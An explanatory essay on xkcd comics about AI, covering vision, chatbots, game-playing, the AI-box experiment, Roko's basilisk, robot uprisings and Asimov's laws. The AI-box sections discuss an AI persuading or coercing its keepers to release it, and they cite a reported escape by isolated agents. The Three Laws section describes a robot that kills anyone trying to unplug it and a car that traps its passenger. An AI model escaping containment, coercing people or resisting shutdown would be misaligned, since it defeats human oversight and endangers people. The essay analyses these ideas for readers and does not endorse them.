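# Randall Munroe's xkcd comics on AI risk, alignment and the AI-box experiment

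## Randall Munroe, the form of an xkcd comic, and his forecasts of what computers could do

xkcd is a webcomic that the American cartoonist Randall Munroe has drawn since 2005. Most of its strips concern science, mathematics, programming or romance, and artificial intelligence has come up throughout its run. Some of the AI strips bear on AI risk, the possibility that AI systems will do serious harm, either because someone directs them to (misuse) or because they act against the wishes of the people responsible for them (loss of control). Others bear on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers or users intend. One strip, #1450, takes its title from the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person plays an AI sealed in a computer and tries to talk another person into releasing it. Munroe also writes *What If?*, a series of articles that answer readers' hypothetical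 questions, and one of those articles imagines a robot uprising.

Several of the earlier AI strips are about what computers could and could not do when Munroe drew them, rather than about danger. Enough has happened since then to check whether he was right.

### Munroe's career

Munroe's background is in physics and practical robotics, not AI research. He studied physics at Christopher Newport University in Virginia. Before xkcd, he worked on robots at NASA's Langley Research Center in the same state, according to his short biography on the comic's site. The Harvard Gazette (2022) says he worked on computers and robots. According to *Randall Munroe*, a page on explain xkcd, the wiki where fans annotate every comic, he was a contractor and turned to the comic full-time in October 2006, after NASA stopped renewing his contract. In a 2008 remark saved by the programmer Simon Willison, Munroe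 said his main achievement at NASA was lassoing a robot with network cable and having it pull him around the hallways "charioteer-style".

The first comics were scans from old notebooks. According to explain xkcd, Munroe posted thirteen of them to the blogging site LiveJournal on 30 September 2005 and opened xkcd.com on 1 January 2006. New strips come out every Monday, Wednesday and Friday. *What If?* grew out of reader mail. Munroe told the physicist Sean Carroll that readers began sending him science questions they thought too silly to bother a real scientist with, and that he would spend six hours answering one. He collected the answers in books in 2014 and 2022. His method is to accept an absurd premise without asking how it came about, "press play", and work out what would happen next under ordinary physics.

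### How a comic makes its point

An xkcd strip is usually a black-and-white drawing of stick figures in one or a few panels. The figures have no faces, so the strips rely almost entirely on dialogue. Some strips add a narrator's comment as a caption under the drawing. Every strip on xkcd.com also has a title text, an extra line that appears when a reader hovers over the image. Fans have named the recurring figures: Cueball is a bald everyman, Megan and Ponytail are women distinguished by their hair, and Black Hat is a man who enjoys causing trouble. The xkcd.com transcripts for the strips below use "Person", "Figure" and "Woman programmer" instead of these names.

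This makes it hard to infer Munroe's opinions from his comics. A line in a speech bubble belongs to a character, who may be the butt of the joke, while a caption is closer to the author's own voice. The title text can be either. Under one of the strips below it is plain history, and under another it is nonsense about a sex doll. Munroe has also declined to settle what his comics mean. Marissa Martinelli, who interviewed him for Slate, wrote that he had not spent much time on the fan wiki and believed instead in "the death of the author", quoting only that last phrase from him. The phrase is from a 1967 essay by the French critic Roland Barthes, who argued that a writer's intentions should not govern how people read a text. Munroe does correct facts about himself. He told Martinelli in the same interview that he really was raised a Quaker, after a wiki user had guessed that the detail was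 a prank on Wikipedia.

The remark is a reason to distinguish fans' readings from Munroe's views, but the comics still express views. A joke about computers usually depends on some claim about computers being true, and one can ask whether it is. Munroe's views are easier to identify in the *What If?* articles, where he states his assumptions and marks his guesses. He told Carroll, "I have an instinct to hedge on things", which a three-panel strip leaves him no room to do.

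### "Tasks" and the bird problem

xkcd #1425, "Tasks", shows the form at work in a single panel. A figure stands behind a programmer at her desk and describes an app. When a user takes a photo, the app should check whether the user is in a national park. That is easy, the programmer answers, and she needs a few hours. The app should also check whether the photo is of a bird. For that, she says, "I'll need a research team and five years." The caption observes that programmers can struggle to get across to other people which requests are easy and which are "virtually impossible".

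The joke depends on the two requests sounding similarly difficult. The first may even sound harder to most people, since few could tell from a snapshot whether it was taken inside a park, while a small child can point at a bird. For a computer in 2014, the second was harder. A phone records its coordinates with the photo, and a geographic information system (the "GIS lookup" in the dialogue) stores every park's boundary as coordinates, so the program only has to test whether a point lies inside a shape. Nobody can write a similar definition of a bird in pixels, because the pixels change completely with the species, pose, light and distance.

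Fans on the explain xkcd wiki's page *1425* read the strip as an illustration of Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make machines do things people find hard, such as playing checkers, and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perception. Munroe does not mention Moravec. In his title text, he writes that in the 1960s Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had a couple of undergraduates spend the summer programming a computer to identify objects through a camera, and expected them to finish by autumn. "Half a century later, we're still working on it", Munroe adds. The wiki dates the project to 1966 and credits Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, with drafting the plan. One commenter there doubts that Minsky assigned it.

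The strip came out on 24 September 2014. Within four weeks the photo-sharing site Flickr had put a working answer online, a page called PARK or BIRD; a reader linked to it from the wiki on 20 October. Flickr said it already had the technology when the comic appeared. Its vision team had spent about a year training a deep convolutional neural network to recognise more than 1,000 kinds of thing, including birds. Such a network processes an image in a series of layers, each using the output of the one before. After training on millions of images, the first layers respond to edges and corners, later ones to shapes such as eyes and beaks, and even later ones to heads and wings. The network outputs a short list of numbers, which a simple yes-or-no classifier for each kind of object uses to determine whether the image contains that object.

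So "virtually impossible" was out of date on the day Munroe published it, at least for a company with a research team and a very large stock of photographs. The programmer's actual estimate was more accurate. Flickr did need a research team, and its developers, whom the wiki quotes, said the bird half took them less than five years and still had "room for improvement". On the strip's tenth anniversary, Willison noted that the bird check had gone from PhD-level work to trivially easy, and that several free models could do it.

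Willison also thought the caption had aged well. He argued that telling easy requests from hard ones still takes long experience, and that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, had made this worse because it is so hard to guess what they can do reliably. His example was a user who could not understand why a small app built with the chatbot Claude was unable to analyse images when Claude itself could. A security setting stopped the app from calling the model, which no one could have known from the request. Willison's argument seems right. The caption, which is the better half of the joke, is about explaining difficulty to someone who cannot see it, and that remains a problem even though computers can now recognise birds easily.

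### Where machine vision stands now

Minsky's students were supposed to get a computer to identify the objects in a scene, which requires more than spotting a bird. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 current models on 544 questions that most people find easy, some in text and some with pictures. One picture question asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers, who work at Google, also scored consistency, counting a success only when a model was right across repeated runs and closely related versions of the same question. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure.

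Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. But the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than it did on text. Kelly and colleagues built each set of four from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong and that it would seem absurd for an advanced AI to fail. Because the test targets these known weak spots, models would score higher on everyday photographs.

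Other tests from 2026 had similar results, some of them much worse for the models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 problems that require going over an image bit by bit, for instance to count separate regions. In July, three people averaged 96.1% and the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, though newer models have come out since. Before *HumanSightBench* (2026) added the newer GPT-6 Astra to its comparison, all eight models had failed the same 461 of its 2,876 visual questions on all three attempts. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures by cause and attributes 53% to visual perception and 5% to abstract reasoning. In a fifth of all the failures, the model misidentified an object, a person or a person's role.

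These cases were picked to be hard for machines. Still, Munroe's title text has held up better than the "virtually impossible" in his caption, because computers can now recognize a bird in a photo but people are still working on getting them to identify the objects in a scene.

### Chatbots and games

Munroe had drawn the same contrast three years earlier, about conversation rather than vision. In xkcd #948, "AI", from 2011, one character asks another about a video in which two copies of Cleverbot, a popular chatbot, talk to each other. The laptop says, "I am not a robot. I'm a unicorn." The second character finds it hilarious but explains that the program is only "clumsily sampling a huge database of lines people have typed". The first replies that computers have mastered chess and can drive across a desert but cannot manage five minutes of normal conversation, then asks, "Is it just me,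 or have we created a Burning Man attendee?" Burning Man is an annual festival in the Nevada desert, and the title text adds that computers and attendees both react poorly to showers.

The video was real, and (Roughly) Daily's *The Ghost in the Machine…*, a blog post of 1 September 2011, credits it to Cornell University's Creative Machines Lab. *948*, on the fan-written wiki explain xkcd, instead describes two Google Home speakers talking on a livestream. That cannot be right, because Google did not sell those speakers until 2016. The wiki is reliable for transcripts but much less reliable for background.

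Know Your Meme describes a test of Cleverbot at a festival in Guwahati, India, in which thirty volunteers each held a four-minute typed conversation, half with a person and half with the chatbot. The volunteers and an audience then voted on how human the replies seemed. Cleverbot scored 59.3% and the real people 63.3%. The test is weak evidence against the strip's five-minute line, despite the close scores, because the real people did so badly that the voters cannot have been telling the two apart very well. A reply can also sound human without belonging to a sensible conversation. The characters' verdict was reasonable in 2011 and remained so until large language models overturned it about a decade later.

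Strip #1002, "Game AIs", is the closest of the three to a forecast. Munroe published it on 11 January 2012. It is a chart titled *Difficulty of Various Games for Computers* that runs from easy at the top to hard at the bottom. At the top are games that computers play perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four (1995) and checkers (2007). Below them are games in which computers beat the best people, including Scrabble, chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Munroe dates a computer's first win against a top chess player to February 1996 and the last human win against a top computer to November 2005, nearly ten years later.

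The comic lists four games below chess and *Jeopardy!* that computers still lost, with the note that "focused R&D could change this". R&D did change this for at least three of them. The dates here come from fans' additions to explain xkcd's *1002*.

| Game, from easier to harder in Munroe's order | What happened |
|---|---|
| StarCraft | Programs reached expert level by about 2019; whether they beat the very best players is disputed |
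| Poker | The program Libratus beat four leading professionals at the two-player game, January 2017 |
| Arimaa | A program won the Arimaa Challenge, April 2015 |
| Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one, March 2016, and the top-ranked player in May 2017 |

Arimaa is a board game that its inventor designed to be hard for computers and easy for his four-year-old son. Pluribus, a successor to Libratus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, so the wiki's entry saying that people are still better than computers at poker with more than two players is out of date.

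StarCraft, a war game played in real time with limited sight of the enemy, is the one game where it is unsettled whether computers can beat the best players. Top players were still beating the programs easily when the University of Alberta's *Changing the Game* discussed what might follow AlphaGo's victory. *Games AIs Play*, a later review of the field, credits AI with expert-level play in StarCraft II. Commenters on the wiki wrote in 2019 and 2020 that AlphaStar, the program from Google's DeepMind, still lost to the Finnish champion Serral and sometimes trapped its own tanks in its base. That software is now more than six years old, so their comments are weak evidence of what an AI could do at the game today.

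Munroe's hedge was good, but his order was nearly backwards. He ranked Go and Arimaa as harder than poker and StarCraft, yet computers beat top human players at Go and Arimaa first. He was, however, ranking how well computers played in 2012, and he gave no dates. When computers master a game also depends on who decides to spend money on it, and DeepMind spent a great deal on Go.

The last group, games at which computers "may *never* outplay humans", is mostly a joke. Snakes and Ladders is pure luck, so no player can be better at it than another. Seven Minutes in Heaven, in which two teenagers go into a closet together, has no winner. The title text jokes that its human champion is Ken Jennings, the *Jeopardy!* champion whom IBM's Watson had beaten the year before, and that a Honda-built doll has yet to defeat him. Calvinball, from the newspaper strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, has rules that the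 players invent as they go. Only Mao looks like a serious entry. In this card game, newcomers have to work out the rules from the penalties they receive, and the winner of each round adds a new rule. One fan on the wiki thinks a self-learning program could manage easily, since every penalty is feedback. Another answers that the rules can cover how a player sits, or what to say when somebody else lays down a king, so the program would have to watch the whole table as well as the cards.

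## The "AI-Box Experiment" comic and the attention it brought to Roko's basilisk

Munroe published strip #1450, "AI-Box Experiment", on 21 November 2014. It is about a computer that may be too good at a task, whereas his strips about birds, chatbots and games are about whether a computer is good enough. It needs more explanation than most because its drawing and title text refer to different internet debates. Both involve Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded LessWrong, the forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place.

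### The argument about the box

An AI box is a sealed computer meant to let a dangerous AI affect the world only by talking to its keepers. The idea appeals to people who worry about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. They reason that an AI with no other link to the outside can't do harm while its keepers make sure it is safe.

In 2002, Yudkowsky published an objection as a short dialogue. One speaker argues that the keepers are part of the security system, and "Humans are not secure." A mind that thinks faster and better than its keeper could make the keeper want to let it out. The other speaker answers that he can always say no, whatever the AI tells him.

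The AI-box experiment tests that answer. The AI player and the keeper, called the Gatekeeper, type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. If the AI is still in the box at the end, the AI player pays the Gatekeeper a small sum. Yudkowsky wrote full rules after the first two games. The AI player may lie and may promise anything inside the story, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. Tricking the Gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI does not count. The Gatekeeper may argue, refuse to argue or drop out of character, but has to keep talking.

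Some of the rules favour the AI. If the Gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply "here it is", and both players must treat the cure as real. The AI player also decides the result of any test that the Gatekeeper runs on the AI.

Neither player may reveal anything but the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky made this rule because he thought sceptics who read a transcript would say they would not have fallen for that argument. He has never published his own transcripts, and says he used no special trick.

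### What the games can show

Yudkowsky played five games and won three. He beat Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean that July for $20. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let the AI out. He played three of these games, winning the first and losing the next two. He then stopped playing, and later wrote that he had not liked the person he became when he started to lose.

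Justin Corwin, another AI player, ran 26 games. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* page, Corwin approached his opponents and set no time limit, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had come to him. The page gives no separate score for Corwin and says only that the two men got out on "many - but not all" occasions.

Even one win matters, because it shows that a person who was certain no words could change their mind can be persuaded by another human in two hours. A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

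The games cannot show how often this would happen. Even if the players had been a random sample, three wins in five would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were far from random, because at the time he wrote the rules, Yudkowsky accepted only opponents who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. That selects for people who are overconfident, and for people who enjoy arguing about superintelligence and will take an imaginary one seriously. The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* doubts that Yudkowsky, if he were in prison, could talk a guard into releasing him within a few hours.

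Another problem is that a Gatekeeper who gives in loses only a few dollars and frees nobody, so they have little reason to hold out. Both of Yudkowsky's losses came when his opponents had serious money at risk, though so did one of his wins. Secrecy makes all of this harder to judge. A LessWrong reader wondered whether the AI player had argued that a win would bring in donations for AI research. Another replied that the rules would forbid it, but without transcripts nobody outside the games can check. One Gatekeeper who released the AI has since written that they still favour boxing where it makes sense, so Yudkowsky cannot have found an argument against boxing that convinces everyone who hears it.

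Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. People have kept playing, and at least one later Gatekeeper has published an account, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

The game also covers only one means of escape, in which the AI persuades a single Gatekeeper who has the authority to release it. The rules leave out persuading anyone else, such as a night janitor with a phone, and they leave out hacking. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face without having to persuade anyone to release them.

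### What happens in the comic

Munroe turns the role-play into a real box with an AI inside. In the first of eight panels of xkcd's *AI-Box Experiment* (2014), Black Hat asks Cueball what is in a box wired to a laptop, and Cueball answers, "The AI-Box Experiment". A close-up of the box shows a label that says it contains a superintelligent AI and should not be opened. Cueball explains that such an AI "can convince anyone of anything", so nobody who can talk to it can keep it contained. In the third panel he adds that it can always get people to let it out. Black Hat replies, "Cool. Let's open it."

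Black Hat picks up the box, which pulls out the wire, and shakes the AI loose while Cueball shouts at him to wait. The AI is a small glowing star. In the fifth panel it says, all in lower case, "hey. i liked that box. put me back." Black Hat says no. The star then fills the panel with blinding light and demands in huge capitals to go back. Black Hat says, "Aaa! OK!!!" The star flies back in, and in the last panel the two men stare at the closed box in silence.

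Cueball states the argument fairly, if too strongly. He says "always" where Yudkowsky wrote that a superhuman AI could "probably" take over a human mind through a text terminal. The first half of the joke is that the argument doesn't matter, because Black Hat lets the AI out before it says anything. This is a good practical objection to boxes, and simpler than Yudkowsky's. A box is only as secure as the least careful person who can open it, and that person may not need to be persuaded.

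The second half reverses the role-play, since the AI now has to get Black Hat, who has just refused, to put it back in the box. Fans disagree about how it does so. The main text of explain xkcd's *1450* treats the scene as persuasion but allows that the AI may have threatened Black Hat. One commenter calls it plain coercion. Another replies that Munroe could not write a superintelligent argument, so he drew a light show instead. Black Hat's scream suggests coercion.

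### Would an AI that likes its box be safe?

The ending seems reassuring at first, because nobody has to guard the box if the AI prefers to stay inside. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom have discussed a similar idea for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, including ways to motivate it to stay in its box. According to explain xkcd, the case for such designs is that it may be easier to specify the goal "stay in the box and answer questions" than to specify everything an AI should do for the good of the world.

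In a LessWrong thread called *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a reader remarked that an AI whose goal was to stay in a box might still want to take over the universe. Yudkowsky agreed. He wrote that an oracle that would manipulate outside events to avoid ever leaving is "not a very good Oracle design", because it has every reason to set up a second AI outside to keep it in. Another reader predicted that the AI in Munroe's comic would soon come out for ten minutes, just long enough to start the destruction of all life on Earth, so that no one could ever open the box again.

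The objection depends on a difference between two goals that sound alike. An AI with the goal "do nothing outside the box" has no reason to interfere with anyone. If its goal is "make sure that I remain in the box", people like Black Hat are a threat, and the AI has a reason to control them. Munroe's star plainly has the second goal, since it overpowers a human the first time one gets in its way. If anyone takes the comic as an argument for contented AIs, the star's behavior is evidence against that argument. The star says it went back in because it liked the box, though some fans suggest it did so to protect humanity.

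### The title text and Roko's argument

The title text turns to Roko's basilisk. Its speaker claims to be helping to create an AI that will forever torture anyone who "failed to make fun of the Roko's Basilisk people."

Roko's basilisk is an argument that a LessWrong user called Roko posted in July 2010. LessWrong's page on it begins with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way end up with $1 each. But if you are playing against an exact copy of yourself, the copy will do whatever you do, so you should cooperate. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless" decision theory, in which an agent takes account of such links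 between its own choice and another's even when neither choice causes the other.

Roko built on this in four steps:

1. The link could hold across time. Suppose Alice lives before Bob but knows exactly how Bob will reason. If Bob is the sort of agent who will reward her for leaving him money and hurt her otherwise, she has a reason to pay, although Bob does not exist yet.
2. Bob could be a benevolent superintelligence. It would want to exist as early as possible, because it could start saving lives sooner.
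3. It might therefore commit itself to punishing people who knew about the risks to humanity's survival and did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. Expecting this, people would give more.
4. The threat works best on people who have thought about it, since only they can work out what the AI would do. Merely reading the argument would put you in danger.

The last step gave the argument its name, after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko offered the scenario as a reason never to build the kind of AI that Yudkowsky favoured, but editors of RationalWiki, a sceptics' website that became the main public source on the affair, thought he was promoting Yudkowsky's programme.

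### The ban, and why most readers reject the argument

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years. Roko had mentioned that one person at Yudkowsky's research institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky said he imposed the ban partly to prevent more nightmares and partly because thinking about such blackmailers in detail might give them a motive to carry out their threats. Many outsiders concluded that he and his readers believed in the basilisk.

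Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko was right. He said he had been shocked that someone who believed he had found a harmful idea would promptly publish it. He also feared that some variant might work, and he saw no benefit to anyone in spreading any version. His angry comment from 2010 partly supports this account. In it, he advised people to ignore all such blackmail and doubted that anyone knew enough to fall victim to it. But he also warned, in capitals, about giving superintelligences a motive for evil. Readers could hardly have told from the comment that he rejected Roko's scenario, and he concedes that he failed to make this clear.

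The simplest objection to the basilisk is that once the AI exists, torturing people for what they did earlier would use up resources and could not change the past. Roko appealed to unusual decision theories to get around this, but those theories require each side to know a great deal about how the other reasons, and no human knows that much about a future AI. When people lack that knowledge, the AI does best if they believe the threat and it never carries it out.

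People can also adopt a policy of never giving in to blackmail. A blackmailer who knows this has nothing to gain from a threat. One reader in the LessWrong thread objected that the AI might, like a fanatic, commit itself to punishing everyone who refuses, even if it gained nothing. The AI would benefit from this commitment only if enough people gave in, and people who cannot inspect the AI cannot know that it has committed itself. Still, LessWrong acknowledges that nobody has formally worked out a decision theory that is immune to blackmail.

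Munroe's title text suggests another objection. Pascal's wager holds that you should believe in God because the possible reward and punishment are infinite, and the usual reply is that a different god might punish you for that belief. The anthropologist Beth Singler compared the basilisk to the wager in her article *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, and a reader in the thread made the same point about inconsistent gods. An AI that torments people for failing to mock the basilisk is like the different god in that reply. The objection is not conclusive, because humans will build any future AI and so some kinds are likelier than others, and one that punishes people for not mocking the basilisk is less likely than most. But the objection shows how easily anyone can invent a threat of this form, and why an invented threat is a poor guide to action.

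The writer Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, counted "only a few" people who took Roko's basilisk very seriously. In 2025, The New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, who is associated with a small group called the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the idea.

### How LessWrong took the comic

The thread about #1450 had 234 comments, and much of it was good-humoured. One reader joked that people who post about the basilisk are doomed to a universe in which every other post is about the basilisk. Another proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for Yudkowsky's institute. Someone objected that the mascot was already a paperclip, a reference to a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

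Others were annoyed, including a regular xkcd reader who complained that many people would now meet the AI-box experiment for the first time alongside "an unimportant, extremely speculative idea" that they were being told to mock. The complaint is partly fair. The box argument concerns a safety measure that people do propose, while the basilisk is a curiosity, and a newcomer could easily take them for the same kind of idea. But the basilisk appears only in the title text, and the panels alone give a short and fairly accurate statement of why boxes might fail.

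Yudkowsky drew the harshest criticism. He had posted a comment of about twelve paragraphs on Reddit's xkcd forum, attacking RationalWiki, which neither the comic nor anyone in the discussion had mentioned. The moderators removed it under their rule about being nice and later restored an edited version. On LessWrong, even admirers thought the tone was a mistake. One drafted a cheerful apology he might have written instead, which said that he had overreacted and that everyone had overreacted to that, and suggested some better things to read. A few defended him, arguing that critics would have found fault with any response.

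Several readers wanted a page that explained the basilisk without jargon or hurt feelings. One pointed out that a search for the subject brought up RationalWiki first and nothing from Yudkowsky on the first page of results. LessWrong has since published such a page. Another reader saw "a missed opportunity" because xkcd had put the dangers of superintelligence before a huge audience, but the conversation had gone straight back to an old internet quarrel. The ban and the long replies had done more than Munroe's title text to keep that quarrel going.

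The basilisk had already drawn attention before the comic appeared. The discussion site MetaFilter had a thread about it on 15 June 2014, titled *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*. In July, four months before the comic, Slate ran David Auerbach's article calling it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Munroe could therefore count on some readers to recognise the name. A LessWrong user asked whether the comic had caused a spike in traffic, but nobody replied with figures, so we can only guess at its effect. Interest rose again in 2018 for reasons unrelated to xkcd, when a joke about the basilisk brought together Elon Musk and the singer Grimes, and outlets such as The Conversation explained the idea again.

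### Two later jokes about boxes

Munroe returned to the AI-box idea a year later in strip #1601, "Isolation", which shows generations of people complaining that new inventions, from books to smartphones, stop people from talking to each other. When the linguistics blog Language Log posted the strip as *Take A Hint* (2015), a commenter traced such complaints back some 24 centuries, to Plato's remarks on writing. In the strip's title text, someone in 2060 laments the passing of the "gregarious superintelligent AI, happily talking its way out of a box" and complains that the new "quantum hyper-beings" are so absorbed in simulating universes that they do not notice they are in boxes.

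This is a third kind of AI, one that wants neither to leave the box nor to stay in it. It avoids the problem with the star in #1450, because an AI that does not care whether the box is open has no reason to control the people who might open it. But it might still want more computers for its simulations, which would give it a reason to care about the outside world.

In #2635, "Superintelligent AIs", from June 2022, three AIs float above Cueball and Megan without boxes. explain xkcd's *2635* gives their lines. One is explaining what Alan Turing really meant by his test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. Another says, "But suppose the AI in the box told the human that..." The third has a new, three-track version of the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. According to the caption,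 AI researchers made these AIs, so "what happened shouldn't have been a surprise."

The joke is loosely about alignment, in that the machines have picked up their makers' interests, whether or not anyone meant them to. It was half right as a prediction, because language models do pick up habits of thought from people, but mostly from the wide range of people whose writing they train on, few of whom are AI researchers. Fans on the wiki gave the unfinished sentences to a version of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, which completed the one about the box with "there was no AI in the box".

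The title text reverses a line from the film *Jurassic Park*. In the film, the mathematician Ian Malcolm scolds the people who brought back the dinosaurs for being so preoccupied with whether they could that they never asked whether they should. In Munroe's version, the scientists were "so preoccupied with whether or not they should" that they forgot to ask if they could. Munroe is making fun of a field that had spent years debating the ethics of a machine nobody knew how to build. The wiki suggests that the strip was a response to the Google engineer Blake Lemoine's claim that month that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient.

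The line was fair to some of the people on LessWrong, who had argued about boxed superintelligences since long before capable chatbots existed. It was already less fair to the companies, which were finding out what they could build. In December 2026 the joke reads as dated. Full superintelligence does not exist yet, but AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Malcolm's original complaint now fits those laboratories better than Munroe's reversal does.

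## Comics and an article on robots, weapons and the people who command them

### "Robot Apocalypse"

A reader named Rob Lombino asked *What If?* how long humanity would last in a robot apocalypse. In *Robot Apocalypse* (2012), Munroe answered that the uprising would mostly fail, because his experience had taught him that "Robots never, ever work right." As a teenager he had entered robotics competitions and built underwater vehicles at home. His undergraduate project was on robot navigation, and he had also worked at NASA.

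Munroe's answer depends on the assumption that nobody has invented anything new, but someone has reprogrammed every existing machine to "blindly attack us". He works out how far each would get. Most lab robots fall over as they charge at the door, and the few that reach the corridor end up in a bathroom, attacking a paper towel dispenser. Phones vibrate towards the edge of the kitchen table, where they might fall on a bare toe. Factory robots can't leave the factory floor, so people only have to step out of reach. Military drones are dangerous, but many are in hangars, and the ones in the air soon run out of fuel and missiles.

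Munroe argues that cars would mainly endanger people who were already driving. A parked car in 2012 had no way to see people, so it could only accelerate blindly, and there are many more trees and telephone poles to hit than pedestrians. To estimate how many cars are moving at an average moment, Munroe divides the roughly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year by an average speed of 30 miles per hour, which gives 100 billion hours of driving. A year has 8,760 hours, so about 11 million cars are moving at any given time. Munroe rounds this to ten million, about one car for every thirty Americans. Their drivers could still turn the wheel and pull the parking brake. He concludes that cars would take "a heavy toll, but not a decisive one".

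The rounding doesn't change the conclusion, since most people in the country would not be in cars even if the estimate were twice as high. Munroe's machines don't plan, so they wouldn't wait for rush hour, when more people are on the road.

### The exception for nuclear weapons

The article is no longer reassuring when it turns to nuclear weapons. People have to turn the keys, but they act on information that computers carry and display. Munroe writes that if all those computers were hostile, they could lie, and that although some people would ignore a false launch order, "some certainly wouldn't".

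Something close to this has happened by accident. In September 1983, a Soviet computer warning system reported incoming American missiles. Much depended on the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, who correctly judged that the report was a false alarm.

Munroe then offers some hope. Machines that want to replace humanity, and not only destroy it, have to survive the war. Computers are usually in the same places as people, and a nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that ruins electronic circuits. A few bombs set off in the upper atmosphere could wipe out nearly all the machines. Munroe ends by asking whether the machines have ever played tic-tac-toe, a reference to the film *WarGames*, in which a military computer plays the game against itself until it works out that nuclear war, like tic-tac-toe, has no winner.

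Journalists took the article as good news. io9's *This is how a real robot uprising would play out* called Munroe's uprising "pretty innocuous". Smithsonian Magazine's *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse* quoted the passage about lying computers but took his point to be that "you can probably stop worrying". These readings are too cheerful, because Munroe's hope includes the case where the attack has already "doomed our civilization", and it disappears if the machines do not care whether they survive.

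Many of the jokes depend on the hardware of 2012. Robots can now open doors, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, so a hostile car could run people over. Other conclusions have lasted better. Drones still need people to refuel and rearm them. The nuclear scenario requires no robot bodies, only people who believe what they see on a screen, and people rely on screens more than they did in 2012.

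Munroe also left out intelligence, which is the main concern of most people who worry about AI. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, addresses readers who find the idea of AI going to war with humans "comical and wild". Karnofsky argues that the kind of AI he has in mind could kill, enslave or confine everyone if it had that goal, and leaves the question of why it would for later posts. "Robot Apocalypse" shows that hostility alone does not make a machine dangerous, but this does not answer Karnofsky, because his AIs are also competent.

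### Six ways to order three laws

In the article, the machines attack because Munroe's premise requires it. His strip #1613, "The Three Laws of Robotics", from December 2015, is about what makes a robot dangerous, whether or not it obeys. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. They may not harm a human or let one come to harm, they must obey orders unless this breaks the first law, and they must protect themselves unless this breaks either of the other two. Munroe shortens these to "Don't harm humans", "Obey orders" and "Protect yourself", and tries them in every order. When two laws conflict, the robot follows the higher one. The transcript on explain xkcd's *1613* gives the results.

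| | Order of the laws | What Munroe draws | His label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Don't harm, obey, protect yourself | Only a note to see Asimov's stories | Balanced world |
| 2 | Don't harm, protect yourself, obey | A Mars rover laughs at an order to explore Mars, because it would die | Frustrating world |
| 3 | Obey, don't harm, protect yourself | Robots at war, with mushroom clouds | Killbot hellscape |
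| 4 | Obey, protect yourself, don't harm | The same war | Killbot hellscape |
| 5 | Protect yourself, don't harm, obey | A factory robot will build cars but will vaporize anyone who tries to unplug it | Terrifying standoff |
| 6 | Protect yourself, obey, don't harm | The same war | Killbot hellscape |

The hellscape appears in rows 3, 4 and 6, the only rows where obeying orders ranks above not harming humans. Munroe does not point out this pattern, and he may have judged each row separately, but several fans on the wiki noticed it. The likely reason is that these robots will kill if ordered to, and sooner or later somebody will give the order. One fan concluded that "evil humans are 100% to blame". This goes too far for rows 4 and 6, where the robots also put their own survival above human lives and might kill without an order.

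SelfAwarePatterns' *xkcd: The Three Laws of Robotics* (2015) argues that row 3 doesn't have to end in a hellscape, which is fortunate, according to the post, because row 3 is probably the closest to what people will actually build. The post is right that this outcome isn't inevitable, since guns also fire for whoever holds them, and most places with guns are not at war. A commenter on the wiki added that Asimov's robots would generally take orders from anyone, whereas engineers work hard to make robots obey only authorized people. If the engineers succeed, the outcome in row 3 depends on who is authorized.

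Companies have since tried to build something closer to row 1 by training chatbots to refuse some harmful requests, but users still find ways around the refusals. As another fan put it, the laws are easy to write down but hard to implement.

Row 5 of xkcd's *The Three Laws of Robotics* involves a different danger. The title text describes a self-driving car that happily drives you around until you ask to go to a car dealership. It then locks the doors and politely asks how long humans take to starve, presumably because it expects you to trade it in.

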